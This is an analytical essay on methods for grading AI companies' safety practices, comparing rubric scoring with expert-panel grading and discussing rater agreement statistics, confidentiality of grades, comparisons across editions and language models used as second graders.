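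At the lower threshold, Anthropic clearly leads OpenAI, and Google DeepMind moves slightly ahead of Meta. At the higher threshold, Anthropic and OpenAI tie, and Meta is again ahead of Google DeepMind. Equal weights explain some of the changes in standing, but the two columns of counts differ only in the threshold used.

Yes-or-no items also give companies different incentives than graded scales do. A company that improves a poor policy to a mediocre one raises its score on a graded scale. On a single yes-or-no item, its score rises only when the policy meets the criterion, and further improvement adds nothing.

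A designer can recover some of the lost detail by splitting one graded criterion into several items. The risk tolerance criterion might become two:

1. The framework describes an outcome that the company will not accept in at least one area of risk.
2. It does so for every area of risk that it covers.

Meta would pass both. xAI would pass only the first, because it names a limit for misuse ("more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damages") but none for loss of control. Google DeepMind would fail both. These results rank the three companies in the same order as SaferAI's scores of 75%, 50% and 10%, and a reader can see why xAI lost a point.

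Splitting each of SaferAI's criteria into three would raise the number of decisions needed to grade twelve companies from 780 to 2,340. Splitting can also change the weights without anyone noticing. If every item is worth one point, a subject that the designer divides into six items counts three times as much as one she divides into two, even if she didn't intend to make it more important.

### Where discretion survives

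Anchors can't remove judgment from the scoring, even between similar cases. On the criterion that asks for scenarios with probabilities, OpenAI got 10% for defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Stelling and colleagues note that OpenAI doesn't say what probability of such harm it would accept. xAI got 0%, although its limit of a hundred deaths or $1 billion uses the same kind of figures. It's hard to see why only OpenAI's figures earned credit. The difference is worth only about a quarter of a point, but such differences could add up over 65 criteria.

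Under SaferAI's rule, scorers give discretionary language such as "we may consider" a lower score than a firm commitment, because a framework is supposed to let outsiders know in advance what a company will do. The rule doesn't specify how much lower the score should be.

OpenAI and xAI both scored 50% on halting development. OpenAI firmly commits to stopping at a critical level of ability, but lost marks for not saying whether it would withdraw a model it had already released. xAI lost marks for committing to very little, since it says only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risk is material and unjustifiable. Similarly, Anthropic got 50% for detailed safeguards against misuse that cover only its lower tier of models, and Google DeepMind got 50% for a list of safeguards that it "may include". A reader who cares mainly about whether a company has bound itself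 would want these scores further apart, and would have to look for the wording in the published reasons because the total doesn't show the difference.

Finally, companies can earn their score on some criteria in more than one way. A company's security score is normally a weighted average of how precisely it defines its measures (60%) and how well it shows that they are sufficient (40%). If its process for having outsiders verify the measures scores higher, that score replaces the average. A company that kept its security arrangements secret but committed to a rigorous outside audit could therefore score very well. This is sensible, since publishing security details may help thieves. The same rule applies to safeguards against misuse. So far it has made no difference, because no company's score for outside verification was higher than its average in either area.

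The criterion on justifying excluded risks also offers an alternative that could have made a large difference to Google DeepMind's score. A company can meet it either by giving strong reasons for leaving a risk out or by including all the main risks and dividing loss of control into more specific dangers. Stelling and colleagues say that Google DeepMind is the only company to cover all four areas they suggest, and they praise it for separating out instrumental reasoning, a model's ability to plan toward goals of its own. That appears to meet the second condition, yet Google DeepMind scored 10%.

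The scorer may have thought that one specific danger was too few for full marks. Full marks would have raised Google DeepMind's total by 4.5 points to 25% and moved the company from fifth place to third.

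## Measuring whether graders agree

Another scorer might have read Google DeepMind's framework more generously than SaferAI's scorer did and moved the company up two places. A single set of scores can't show how likely that was. Estimating it requires scores from two or more people working separately, and a measure of how well they agree. The choice of measure matters because the same scores can show good agreement on one measure and mediocre agreement on another.

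### Yes-or-no items

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items on which two graders give the same answer. In the White House study, two authors each scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator, and backed every score with a source and a quotation. They agreed on 363 pairs, or 75.6%, which Wang and colleagues describe as "substantial agreement".

But two people who answered by tossing coins would agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

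kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Chance agreement depends on how often each scorer says yes. The final scores in the White House study average 53.3%. If each scorer also said yes 53.3% of the time, both would say yes by chance on 28.4% of items (0.533 × 0.533) and both would say no on 21.8% (0.467 × 0.467), so chance agreement would be 50.2%. With observed agreement of 75.6%, kappa would be (0.756 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502), or 0.51, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

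The assumption about the yes rates has little effect on kappa. On each disputed item, one scorer said yes and the other said no, so the final score after discussion had to match one of theirs. This limits how far their initial yes rates could have been from the final one. If nobody later changed a score they had agreed on, kappa must lie between about 0.46 and 0.54.

The statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed a widely used scale in 1977 on which a kappa from 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and "substantial" begins at 0.61. They admitted that their cut-offs were arbitrary, but a reader who knows the scale would take "substantial agreement" to mean more agreement than these scorers achieved.

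The 117 disputes average about seven of the 30 items per company. If they went in either direction at random, the two scorers' totals for a company would typically differ by two or three items. Apple satisfied 4 items and OpenAI 25, so no plausible disagreement could reverse their order. But Anthropic satisfied 24, Google 23 and Microsoft 22, so a different pair of scorers could easily have ranked these three and OpenAI in a different order.

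The kappa of 0.51 is also partly due to the scorers knowing which items are easy. For example, every company got the point for reporting its model's capabilities, and none got the point for helping citizens understand AI. Judging by the spread of the final scores, two scorers who knew how many companies pass each item but picked those companies at random would agree about 69% of the time. Against that baseline, the scorers' 75.6% agreement gives a kappa of only about 0.2. This lower kappa is more relevant to ranking companies, because a ranking depends on agreement about which companies pass. The figure is rough, since the final pass rates may differ from the scorers' initial ones.

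Wang and colleagues blame the disagreements mainly on the vague wording of the commitments and on uneven documentation. They were also still writing the detailed criteria while they scored, so new scorers who started with the finished criteria might agree more often. Agreement was stronger in the 2023 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, on which they modeled their method. Its two scorers agreed on 85.2% of 1,000 items. Companies satisfied 37% of those items, so the same assumption about yes rates gives a chance agreement of 53% and a kappa of 0.68. The index's scorers probably agreed more because its team could write indicators that were easy to score, while Wang and colleagues had to use the White House's wording.

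Kappa can mislead when nearly every company gets the same answer. Stelling and colleagues gave all twelve companies either 0% or 10% for looking for new kinds of risk. If two scorers graded that criterion yes or no instead, they would probably both say no to every company. Observed agreement and chance agreement would then both be 100%, and kappa would be undefined because it would be zero divided by zero. If one scorer said yes to a single company, kappa would be 0 even though the scorers agreed on the other eleven. It's best to report percentage agreement and kappa together.

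### Letter grades and percentages

Percentage agreement and ordinary kappa count the difference between a B and a B- the same as the difference between a B and an F. For two scorers who use ordered levels, such as SaferAI's seven, a weighted kappa fixes this by penalising larger disagreements more. A panel needs a measure that can also handle more than two graders and missing grades, because some graders skip some domains.

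Krippendorff's alpha can handle any number of graders, and it still works when some grades are missing:

alpha = 1 − (average disagreement within companies / average disagreement across all grades)

For numerical grades, disagreement is measured as the squared difference between two grades. Alpha is 1 if all graders agree on each company's grade. It is about 0 if two grades for the same company differ, on average, as much as two grades picked at random from the whole set. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, recommended 0.8 as the standard for firm conclusions and about 0.67 as the minimum for tentative ones.

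Suppose three panelists grade three invented companies.

| Company | Lenient panelist | Middle panelist | Strict panelist | Average of all three | Lenient and middle only | Middle and strict only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B+ (3.3) | B- (2.7) | C (2.0) | 2.67 | 3.00 | 2.35 |
| B | C+ (2.3) | C- (1.7) | D (1.0) | 1.67 | 2.00 | 1.35 |
| C | D+ (1.3) | D- (0.7) | F (0) | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.35 |

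The three grades for each company differ from one another by 0.6, 0.7 and 1.3 points, and the average of the squared differences is 0.85. Across all pairs of the nine grades, the average squared difference is 2.13. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.85 / 2.13, or 0.60. That is below Krippendorff's minimum, although the panelists agree perfectly on the order of the companies and the distances between them. They differ only in severity, the tendency of a grader to mark every company lower or higher than other graders do.

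The intraclass correlation, or ICC, can separate severity from other kinds of disagreement. It splits the variation in grades into a part that comes from real differences between companies, a part that comes from severity and a remainder, and it has two main versions:

ICC for absolute agreement = company variance / (company variance + severity variance + remaining variance)

ICC for consistency = company variance / (company variance + remaining variance)

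In the example, the company variance is 1.0, the severity variance is 0.42 and the residual variance is 0. Absolute agreement is 1 / 1.42, or 0.70, and consistency is 1. Absolute agreement is needed to judge whether a company deserves a C+, but consistency is enough to judge which company is safer.

| Measure | Yes-or-no items | Ordered grades | Panels with missing grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | Suitable, but ignores chance | Poor, because a near miss counts as a miss | Usable on the items that two graders share |
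| Cohen's kappa | Suitable for two graders | Suitable in its weighted form | Unsuitable |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Suitable | Suitable | Suitable |
| Intraclass correlation | Rarely used | Suitable if the grades convert to numbers | Suitable only with a more complex statistical model |

For the Future of Life Institute's panel, alpha would be the natural measure of agreement within each domain, and the ICC would be a useful addition where the same people graded every company.

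### Severity

The last two columns of the invented example show how a panelist's severity affects a published index. Suppose the lenient and middle panelists grade one domain, the middle and strict panelists grade another, and each company is equally good in both. The ranking is the same in both domains, but every company scores 0.65 lower in the second, and Company A drops from a B to a C+. A reader could mistake that gap for a weakness in the second domain or, if the columns were successive editions of an index, for a decline across the industry.

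Severity can also change the ranking if different people grade different companies. If only the strict panelist graded company A and only the lenient one graded company B, B would rank higher, with 2.3 to A's 2.0.

Real experts can differ this much. To get human judgments for testing language models, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *AIReg-Bench*, recruited six people with legal training who specialised in regulation. After a training session, the experts read 120 excerpts from technical documentation that a language model had written for fictional systems. Three experts rated each excerpt for the probability that the system complied with a particular article of the EU AI Act, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high).

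Alpha was 0.651, just under Krippendorff's minimum. Marino and colleagues call it a moderate level of agreement but too low for strong conclusions. Much of the disagreement came from two experts, one of whom marked about 0.9 points low and the other 0.6 points high. Without them, alpha rose to 0.786. (Any group will agree better once its outliers leave, so the higher figure flatters the method. Marino and colleagues kept all six experts in their analysis for that reason.)

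The widest split, which was not about severity, concerned a credit scoring system and the article on risk management, where the experts gave scores of 1, 5 and 5. The average is 3.7, which doesn't reflect any expert's judgment. The median is 5, and Marino and colleagues used medians when they compared the language models with the experts. A median limits the influence of one unusual grader. The AI Safety Index uses averages, so a single F can lower the grade of a company that everyone else gave a B.

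An alpha of 0.65 is only a rough guide to how well a panel on AI developers would agree. The lawyers had an easier task in several ways. Each excerpt dealt with a single article, they had a legal text to apply, and the language model was told to make some systems compliant and others not. A safety panelist has to weigh up to ten indicators at once and decide what good practice is. On the other hand, the companies in the AI Safety Index differ a great deal, and larger differences between the things being graded raise alpha.

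Severity may also affect comparisons between the last two editions of the AI Safety Index. Seven of the eight companies that the Future of Life Institute graded in December 2025 scored lower in July 2026. The changes ranged from a fall of 0.55 for DeepSeek to a rise of 0.22 for Meta, and Anthropic's score fell by only 0.01. A uniformly stricter panel would have lowered every score by a similar amount, so severity alone can't explain these changes.

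Panelists disagreed about how to treat companies that publish very little, and this narrower difference could explain part of the change in scores. If a new panelist treated missing information as failure and a departing one had given companies the benefit of the doubt, scores would fall at DeepSeek and Z.ai and hardly move at Anthropic. Scores roughly followed this pattern, but worse conduct at DeepSeek and Z.ai would produce the same result.

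The institute could find out whether the change of panel lowered DeepSeek's score without naming any graders. Four people served on both panels and on the one before, so it could recalculate each edition's scores from their grades alone, in the domains they graded every time. If DeepSeek's score still fell by about half a point, the change of panel wasn't the cause.

### How averaging helps

The Spearman–Brown formula shows how much a panel gains from averaging. It gives the reliability of an average of k graders when r is the reliability of one:

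reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Averaging makes grades more reliable because random errors partly cancel while the real differences between companies stay the same. If a single grader's reliability is 0.4, errors account for 60% of the variance in that person's grades and differences between companies account for 40%, so the error variance is 1.5 times the company variance. Averaging seven graders divides the error variance by seven, to about 0.214 times the company variance. The reliability of the averaged grade is therefore 1 / 1.214, or about 0.82.

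| Reliability of one grader | Three graders | Six graders | Seven graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 0.6 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

The first few graders improve reliability the most. Going from one grader to three raises it from 0.4 to 0.67, while going from six to seven adds only 0.02. The published scores suggest that three people graded current harms in December 2025 and six graded existential safety. If so, adding three graders for current harms would improve the index much more than adding three for existential safety.

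Even a reliability of 0.82 leaves a lot of uncertainty about individual companies. The nine overall scores in the July 2026 edition have a standard deviation of 0.85. If their reliability were 0.82, the typical error would be about 0.36 points for one company's score and about 0.5 points for the gap between two companies. Chance could then explain Anthropic's 0.38-point lead over OpenAI, but not its 1.34-point lead over Meta. The true reliability may be higher, because each overall score averages six domains, or lower, because the same people grade several domains.

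The formula covers only independent errors, not biases that the whole panel shares.

A rubric also benefits from averaging, but over criteria instead of people. A scorer who is too generous to OpenAI on one criterion may be too harsh on the next, and over 65 criteria these errors partly cancel. A general tendency to read discretionary language strictly doesn't cancel, because it affects the scorer's judgment from one criterion to the next. It will lower scores most for the companies that use the most discretionary language.

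### What the main graders report

The main text of the July 2026 index gives no range, standard deviation or agreement statistic for any grade. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges a tension between letting experts choose their own weights and keeping them consistent with one another, but doesn't say how large the inconsistency is.

Readers can't tell from an average how closely the graders agreed. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic averaged 2.43 for current harms, probably from three graders. They could have given a B-, a C+ and a C+, or an A, a C+ and a D.

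Confidentiality is reasonable because it lets panelists be frank about companies that may fund or employ their colleagues. The institute could still report how well panelists agree without revealing who gave which grade, by publishing the number of graders and a single alpha for each domain, calculated over all nine companies.

SaferAI's researchers reviewed one another's scores and, as Stelling and colleagues put it, "iterated until disagreements were minimal". Their final scores don't show how closely they would have agreed independently, because the process itself reduced their disagreements. A reviewer who has read a colleague's score and reasons is also likely to settle near that score, even if she would have chosen another one on her own.

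Each criterion had only one initial scorer, so there is no second independent set of scores to calculate kappa or alpha from. SaferAI could ask someone who hasn't seen the scores to grade a random sample of 100 of the 780 company-criterion pairs, and report a weighted kappa before any discussion. This would take about an eighth of the original scoring work.

The White House study reports an unimpressive agreement figure, but it is the most informative of the three because the graders counted their disagreements before discussing them.

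### Evidence from essays and peer review

No published study has had one group of experts grade AI developers holistically while another group scored the same companies against a rubric. Researchers have studied similar questions in education and peer review for decades.

Holistic grading without a shared standard produces little agreement. In 1961 Paul Diederich, John French and Sydell Carlton of the US Educational Testing Service asked 53 readers from six occupations to sort 300 student essays into nine levels of quality. They gave the readers no criteria. Every essay received at least five different grades, and 94% received at least seven. The median correlation between two readers was 0.31. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average grade from seven such readers would still have a reliability of about 0.76.

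A panel on AI safety should agree more than the essay readers in that experiment did. Diederich and his colleagues deliberately chose readers with different backgrounds, including lawyers and business executives, to see what each group valued. The Future of Life Institute's panelists work in related fields, read the same grading sheets and receive a description of the grading scale. Some of the same differences in values will still remain.

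Anders Jonsson and Gunilla Svingby reviewed 75 studies of scoring rubrics in 2007 and concluded that rubrics make scoring more reliable, especially when they have separate criteria, suit the task and come with examples or training for the scorers. In 2010 Ali Reza Rezaei and Michael Lovorn had people without good training in rubrics grade an essay with and without one. One version of the essay was well written but didn't fully answer the question, and another answered it fully but had many spelling and grammar errors. Graders gave too much weight to the quality of the writing even when they had the rubric, and Rezaei and Lovorn found that a rubric may not improve reliability at all if graders don't know how to use it.

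These results should transfer fairly well to SaferAI's method, in which scorers also read documents and match passages to written levels. SaferAI's criteria are separate and specific to the task, and its published reasons could serve as worked examples for new scorers. But its two initial scorers came from the organisation that designed the rubric, so an outside team with only the written criteria would probably agree less.

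Peer review is closer to what a safety panel does, because experts judge complex work and combine many considerations into one verdict. In 2010, Lutz Bornmann, Rüdiger Mutz and Hans-Dieter Daniel reported an average ICC of 0.34 and an average kappa of 0.17 across 48 studies of journal reviewing, which covered more than 19,000 manuscripts. At that ICC, a panel of three would reach a reliability of about 0.61.

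Grant reviewers may agree even less. In 2018 Elizabeth Pier and colleagues published an experiment that recreated the US National Institutes of Health's review process. Forty-three reviewers assessed 25 real applications, and the researchers found essentially no agreement between reviewers of the same application. The format resembles that of the AI Safety Index, since reviewers considered separate criteria but gave an overall score that no formula determined. However, all 25 applications had eventually won funding, so the experiment tested only whether reviewers agree about differences among good proposals. Safety graders might similarly find it hard to rank Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but they could probably agree that all three do more than Mistral.

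The organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, measured agreement between whole committees instead of individual reviewers. In 2014 they sent 166 papers to two separate committees. Both accepted 22 papers, both rejected 101, and they disagreed about the other 43. They therefore agreed on 74%, almost the same as in the White House study. But because the committees rejected most papers, they would have agreed on 61% by chance, so kappa is only 0.33. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. When the organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, the committees disagreed on 23%, and each again rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

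Each NeurIPS decision already combined several reviewers' views, so averaging hadn't removed the disagreement about papers near the cut-off. The AI Safety Index's letter grades also have cut-offs, and more of them. If its panels were as inconsistent as the NeurIPS committees, a company like OpenAI, whose score is 0.02 below the cut-off for a C+, would get a different letter from a second panel about half the time.

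Conference reviewers see a few papers each, while a safety panelist who grades a domain sees every company in it, so differences in how harshly panelists grade don't distort the ranking. But safety panelists know the companies by name and have read about them for years, so they may agree partly because they have seen the same news reports and know the companies' reputations. A high alpha from such a panel would be weaker evidence of careful grading than the same alpha from reviewers who didn't know whose work they were reading.

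## Checking and repeating a published grade

An outsider might want to check a particular grade even if the panel reported a high alpha. She might want to see the evidence, follow the reasoning from it to the grade, or repeat the grading to see whether she gets the same result. A grader can make one of these possible without the others. The Future of Life Institute publishes more kinds of evidence about each company than SaferAI does, but far less reasoning.

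| What an outsider needs | AI Safety Index | SaferAI ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Grading sheets with links to sources | Quotations from each company's framework |
| Description of each grade | One line per letter in each domain | A checklist for each criterion and a seven-level scale |
| Weights | Each panelist's own, within a domain | A published weight for every criterion |
| Reasons | Selected comments | Reasons for all 780 scores |
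| Individual graders' scores | Confidential | Only the agreed scores |

### A panel grade: OpenAI's C for governance

In July 2026 the panel gave OpenAI a C for governance and accountability. The grading sheet covers four indicators. On company structure, the institute reports that OpenAI is a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public mission) and that a nonprofit foundation controls it. On transparency, it notes that OpenAI publishes its whistleblowing policy. On track record, it lists OpenAI's dismissal in January of an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT. (OpenAI cited sexual discrimination as the reason.)

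The last indicator is the quality of the whistleblowing policy. The institute scored each company's policy from 0 to 10 on 29 items, many taken from international standards and an EU directive. The panel's evidence therefore includes a small rubric. OpenAI scored 10 on acknowledging reports within seven days and 0 on offering an appeal, and it averaged 5.4.

Because the institute publishes all 29 marks, readers can check the averages. OpenAI's is correct, but those for Google, xAI and Mistral don't match their marks. Google's marks average 5.8, but the sheet gives 5.6, apparently because someone recorded the average of four 10s as a 9. These errors are small, although 5.8 would put Google's policy ahead of Anthropic's 5.7 and give it the highest score of the nine.

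The reasoning is much harder to check. The institute quotes a finding that OpenAI's whistleblowing record "is not consistent with [the] policy" and applies it to three other companies. All the published comments on governance are about whistleblowing. None mentions company structure, although it is one of the four indicators and the one on which OpenAI differs most from Google DeepMind, which belongs to an ordinary for-profit company.

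Google DeepMind got a C-, even though its policy scored slightly higher than OpenAI's. Panelists may have marked it down for its structure, for keeping the policy private or for its treatment of employees who object. The panelists mentioned complaints of retaliation, but two of the three recent cases in the sheet concern Google staff outside DeepMind, and a judge dismissed the claims in one of them. Readers can't tell whether any panelist discounted those cases. The written scale doesn't explain the grade, because it describes a C (basic mechanisms with "limited clarity or inconsistent application") but not a C-.

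Changes between editions are also hard to explain. OpenAI had a C+ for governance in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), a two-page summary of the previous edition. The dismissal, the most damaging new item in OpenAI's entry since then, could explain the lower grade, but so could the change in the panel's membership. DeepSeek fell from a D to an F over the same period, though the July sheet lists no incident at DeepSeek that could account for it.

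### A rubric score: the risks that Cohere leaves out

For the criterion on justifying excluded risks, Stelling and colleagues quote the framework of Cohere, which makes models for businesses. Cohere excludes the risks of radiological and nuclear weapons and of models that act autonomously or copy themselves. It argues that studies of the likelihood of these risks are still "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency".

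To meet the criterion, a company needs a strong justification that refers to scientific literature or consensus, to its own threat modeling or to named outside experts. Cohere scored no more than 10%, probably because the passage dismisses a body of research without citing any of it or naming an expert who agrees. Under this criterion, Cohere could improve by citing the studies it finds weak, publishing its own analysis or naming the experts who reviewed its decision.

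Cohere could also dispute the score, because the passage refers to scientific literature, the criterion doesn't define "strong", and SaferAI's scale gives 25% for partially addressing a criterion. A score of 25% would add at least 0.75 points to Cohere's total of 8%. SaferAI might reject that argument, but it could give a specific answer, because the dispute is about one sentence and one rule. OpenAI can't make a comparable argument about its C for governance, because the institute doesn't say which facts kept it from getting a B.

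Publishing the full reasons for a score makes it easier to challenge, but doesn't prove that a second team would give the same score. The reasons can show that a score of 10% is defensible, but 25% may be defensible too. Stelling and colleagues say that publishing their reasons enables both verification and replication. It clearly helps with verification, but replication requires another team to score the same frameworks without reading the published scores first.

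The Future of Life Institute publishes its grading sheets and the blank form that panelists fill in, so another organisation could recruit seven new experts, give them the same 85 pages and compare the averages. This would test the grades while keeping the original panelists' votes secret.

A rubric also lets readers repeat the arithmetic, and in SaferAI's case doing so changes a headline result. Stelling and colleagues give OpenAI 35% for risk governance in their main results but 39% in their detailed table, and the separate scores and weights produce 39%. With that figure, OpenAI's total rises from 33% to 34% and Anthropic's lead almost disappears. Both companies then average 34.25% across the four dimensions, though rounding may hide a small gap. The main results also understate the governance scores of G42, Microsoft, xAI and Google DeepMind by one to four points.

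Detailed scores can also explain why two graders disagree. On SaferAI's criterion for a strong "speak-up culture", xAI scored 75% and OpenAI 10%. The Future of Life Institute ranked them the other way on whistleblowing policies, giving OpenAI 5.4 out of 10 and xAI 1.0. Much of the difference probably arises because SaferAI reads only safety frameworks, and OpenAI's whistleblowing policy is a separate document.

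### Should panel grades stay confidential?

The Future of Life Institute doesn't explain why it keeps individual grades confidential, but it probably does so to let panelists be franker about companies that may fund their colleagues. The grading sheets list a $7.5 million commitment by OpenAI to independent alignment research and a Google DeepMind fund that distributes $5 million to $15 million a year for safety research.

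Confidentiality may also help with recruitment. In a randomised trial at the *British Medical Journal*, published in 1999, Susan van Rooyen and colleagues asked some reviewers to reveal their names to authors. Of these reviewers, 35% declined the job, compared with 23% of those who could stay anonymous. The quality of the reviews hardly changed, so the trial supports using anonymity to fill a panel but not to improve its judgments.

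The argument against keeping individual grades confidential is that outsiders can't spot an outlier, work out how a grader weighs the evidence or detect a bias toward one company. After a vote-trading scandal at the 2002 Winter Olympics, figure skating's governing body stopped revealing which judge had given which mark, to make deals between judges harder to enforce. The economist Eric Zitzewitz later found that the advantage skaters got from having a compatriot on the judging panel had grown slightly. Spectators could still see the individual marks without the judges' names, but the AI Safety Index doesn't publish individual grades even in that form.

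The institute could choose something between full secrecy and named grades.

| What the institute could release | What it would allow | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The number of graders and the range of grades | Readers could see whether the panel broadly agreed | One unusual grader can create a wide range |
| Anonymous grades, shuffled separately for each company | Readers could see whether one outlier moved an average | Nobody can follow a grader from company to company |
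| Anonymous grades under fixed labels, such as "Grader 3" | Readers could check for severity and for unusual treatment of one company | Readers may guess who Grader 3 is |
| Named grades, to an outside auditor only | The auditor could check for outliers and conflicts of interest | Readers have to trust the auditor |

For domains with five or more graders, it seems best to publish the individual grades without names and in shuffled order. The US Federal Reserve similarly publishes each policymaker's interest-rate forecast as an unlabelled dot. With only three graders, readers could often guess who gave an F, especially if one panelist has criticised the company in public. For such small panels, the institute could report only whether removing any one grader would change the company's letter grade.

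### Comparing one edition with the next

Readers can tell whether the industry is improving only by comparing two editions that measure the same thing. The Foundation Model Transparency Index's average fell from 58 to 40 in 2025, partly because companies disclosed less and partly because the test was stricter.

The cleanest way to separate the effect of less disclosure from that of a stricter test is to score one year's disclosures against both sets of indicators. Suppose the 2025 disclosures had averaged 52 on the old indicators. The drop from 58 to 52, a third of the total fall, would then reflect less disclosure, and the rest would reflect the stricter test. Comparing companies only on the indicators that didn't change takes less work, and resembles how exam boards reuse some questions to link one year's test to the next. An outsider can make this comparison if the grader publishes a score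 for every indicator in both editions.

Nobody can recalculate a panel's domain grades to leave out newly added indicators. The Future of Life Institute added two indicators to the current harms domain between December 2025 and July 2026. Of the eight companies in both editions, four got a higher letter in this domain and two got a lower one. Each panelist gave each company a single letter covering all nine indicators, so even the institute can't remove the effect of the two new ones. It could have asked panelists for two letters per company in 2026, one based on the old indicators and one based on all nine. Each panelist who graded the domain would then have given eight extra letters, one for each company in both editions.

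Adding companies also distorts comparisons of averages. The average overall score in the AI Safety Index fell by 0.28 points between those editions, from 1.56 to 1.27. Without Mistral, the July average would have been 1.39, so adding it accounts for about 0.12 points of the fall.

The evidence behind a grade can change too, as it did when SaferAI narrowed its ratings to safety frameworks. Companies also replace their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and Anthropic released version 3 in February 2026. Anyone who wants to reproduce those scores needs the old text, so graders should archive every document they use.

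### AI models as second graders

A language model can score a long document in minutes, so people may want to use one as a second grader. Marino and colleagues tested this on the 120 excerpts that their legal experts had rated for compliance with the EU AI Act. They gave ten models nearly the same instructions as the experts and compared each model's scores with the experts' median score. The next table shows the results for five of the models. Bias is the average difference between the model's score and the experts' median on the five-point scale.

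| Model | Weighted kappa | Rank correlation | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 0.856 | -0.23 |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 0.838 | -0.07 |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 0.842 | +0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.772 | 0.779 | -0.15 |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | 0.798 | +0.74 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, scoring within one point of the experts' median on all but 7 excerpts. Its kappa of 0.863 doesn't show that it was more reliable than the experts, whose alpha was 0.651, because the two statistics measure different things. The model was also compared with the median of three experts, which is steadier than any one expert's score. All ten models are more than a year old, so current ones may do better.

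Some models were lenient. OpenAI's o3 mini scored above the experts' median on 54.2% of the excerpts and below it on only 1.7%. Its bias of 0.74 is about 19% of the scale's range. If the same leniency carried over to SaferAI's ratings, Anthropic's 34% would become about 53%. o3 mini still ranked the excerpts slightly more accurately than Claude Sonnet 4 did, so a lenient model can be useful for ranking companies even if its scores overstate how good they are.

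When Marino and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to be "harsh" and "critical", its bias towards leniency shrank, but it did worse on all three of their other measures.

These results may not carry over to real companies, which write longer frameworks than the fictional excerpts and have reasons to be vague. Marino and colleagues also warn that developers could learn to tailor their documents to an AI grader.

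If a model gives the same score every time, the result is stable for that combination of model, prompt and document. The score may still be wrong, and human experts may disagree with it. Ten runs of one model don't amount to a panel of ten, because every run shares the same biases. Using several models helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

If Gemini, GPT-5 and Claude graded AI developers, they would be grading the companies that made them and those companies' competitors. A model may also repeat SaferAI's published scores from its training data instead of assessing the framework afresh. After a company retires a model, nobody can exactly repeat the grading done with it, so a grader who wants a permanent standard should keep a copy of an openly available model.

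At present, an AI grader is probably most useful for finding scores that people should recheck. SaferAI could have a model score all 780 pairs of company and criterion, then send the pairs where its score differs most from the published one to a researcher who hasn't seen either score. If the model differed from the published scores by more than one point as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro did from the experts, the researcher would have about 45 scores to review.

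## Telling real safety practice from good paperwork

Panels and rubric graders both read safety frameworks that companies write themselves. Critics often say that rubrics reward how well a company writes rather than how it behaves, so a company can raise its ranking by drafting better documents. This is mostly true of today's rubrics, but some kinds of rubric items resist the problem fairly well, and panels are more vulnerable to it than one might expect.

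### Promises on paper

Stelling and colleagues admit that their criteria don't test whether a commitment is any good, and they give examples of weak commitments that could still score well. A company might define thresholds for dangerous abilities but set them too high to catch a dangerous model before release. It might also promise an outside audit and then hire auditors who lack the expertise or independence to find anything, and the scorers would read the same text as if the auditors were good.

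A company can also keep points for a commitment it has broken. xAI still gets credit for committing in its framework to share the results of its safety evaluations, even though it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report such results.

Graders also make the opposite error, scoring a careful company too low because it publishes little. In the White House study, companies averaged 17% on protecting their model weights, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues accept that some companies may have good reasons to keep their security arrangements secret, so a zero could mean either that a company leaves its models unprotected or that it is withholding details that would help thieves. The study also awarded watermarking points to companies that make no audio or images, and credited Meta for protecting children despite the problem with its encryption.

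Wang and colleagues defend their reliance on companies' own disclosures as fair because "companies themselves control their scores". Every company does have the same chance to publish, but one with good writers and poor safety practices can still score well. As a remedy, Wang and colleagues recommend that governments tailor each commitment to the companies it suits and require a public report, perhaps six months later, on what each company did to meet it.

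Stelling and colleagues defend their scores differently. They chose practices they believe companies should document publicly, so a low score means that the framework, read at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. This is a good defense of low scores, since a company that scores 10% has at least failed to tell the public how it will manage its risks. It doesn't support high scores, because a company that scores 75% may only have written a good document. Low scores on a rubric therefore deserve more trust than high ones.

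### The dispute over GPT-4's 48%

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that builds open language models, published the sharpest version of the charge. It criticized the first Foundation Model Transparency Index, from October 2023, which gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a score of 48%. OpenAI had disclosed almost nothing about how it built the model, but still received half the points for "Methods" and "Model Basics". EleutherAI argued that GPT-4 deserved zero by researchers' standards.

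GPT-4 could score so well because the index spread its 100 points over many kinds of documents. Releasing the model weights and training data, which lets outsiders check and reproduce a model, was worth only 3 points by EleutherAI's count. Other points went to terms of service, rules about prohibited users and descriptions of possible harms. EleutherAI compared these last items to a gun company's leaflets about firearm injuries, which may be a good idea but don't make the company more transparent.

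EleutherAI called the index "mostly pay-to-win" because a large company could hire staff to write something about every item, while a small research group couldn't afford to. The index's team had calculated that a developer could score 82% by copying what others already did, and EleutherAI thought this showed companies how to get a high score. It cited Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

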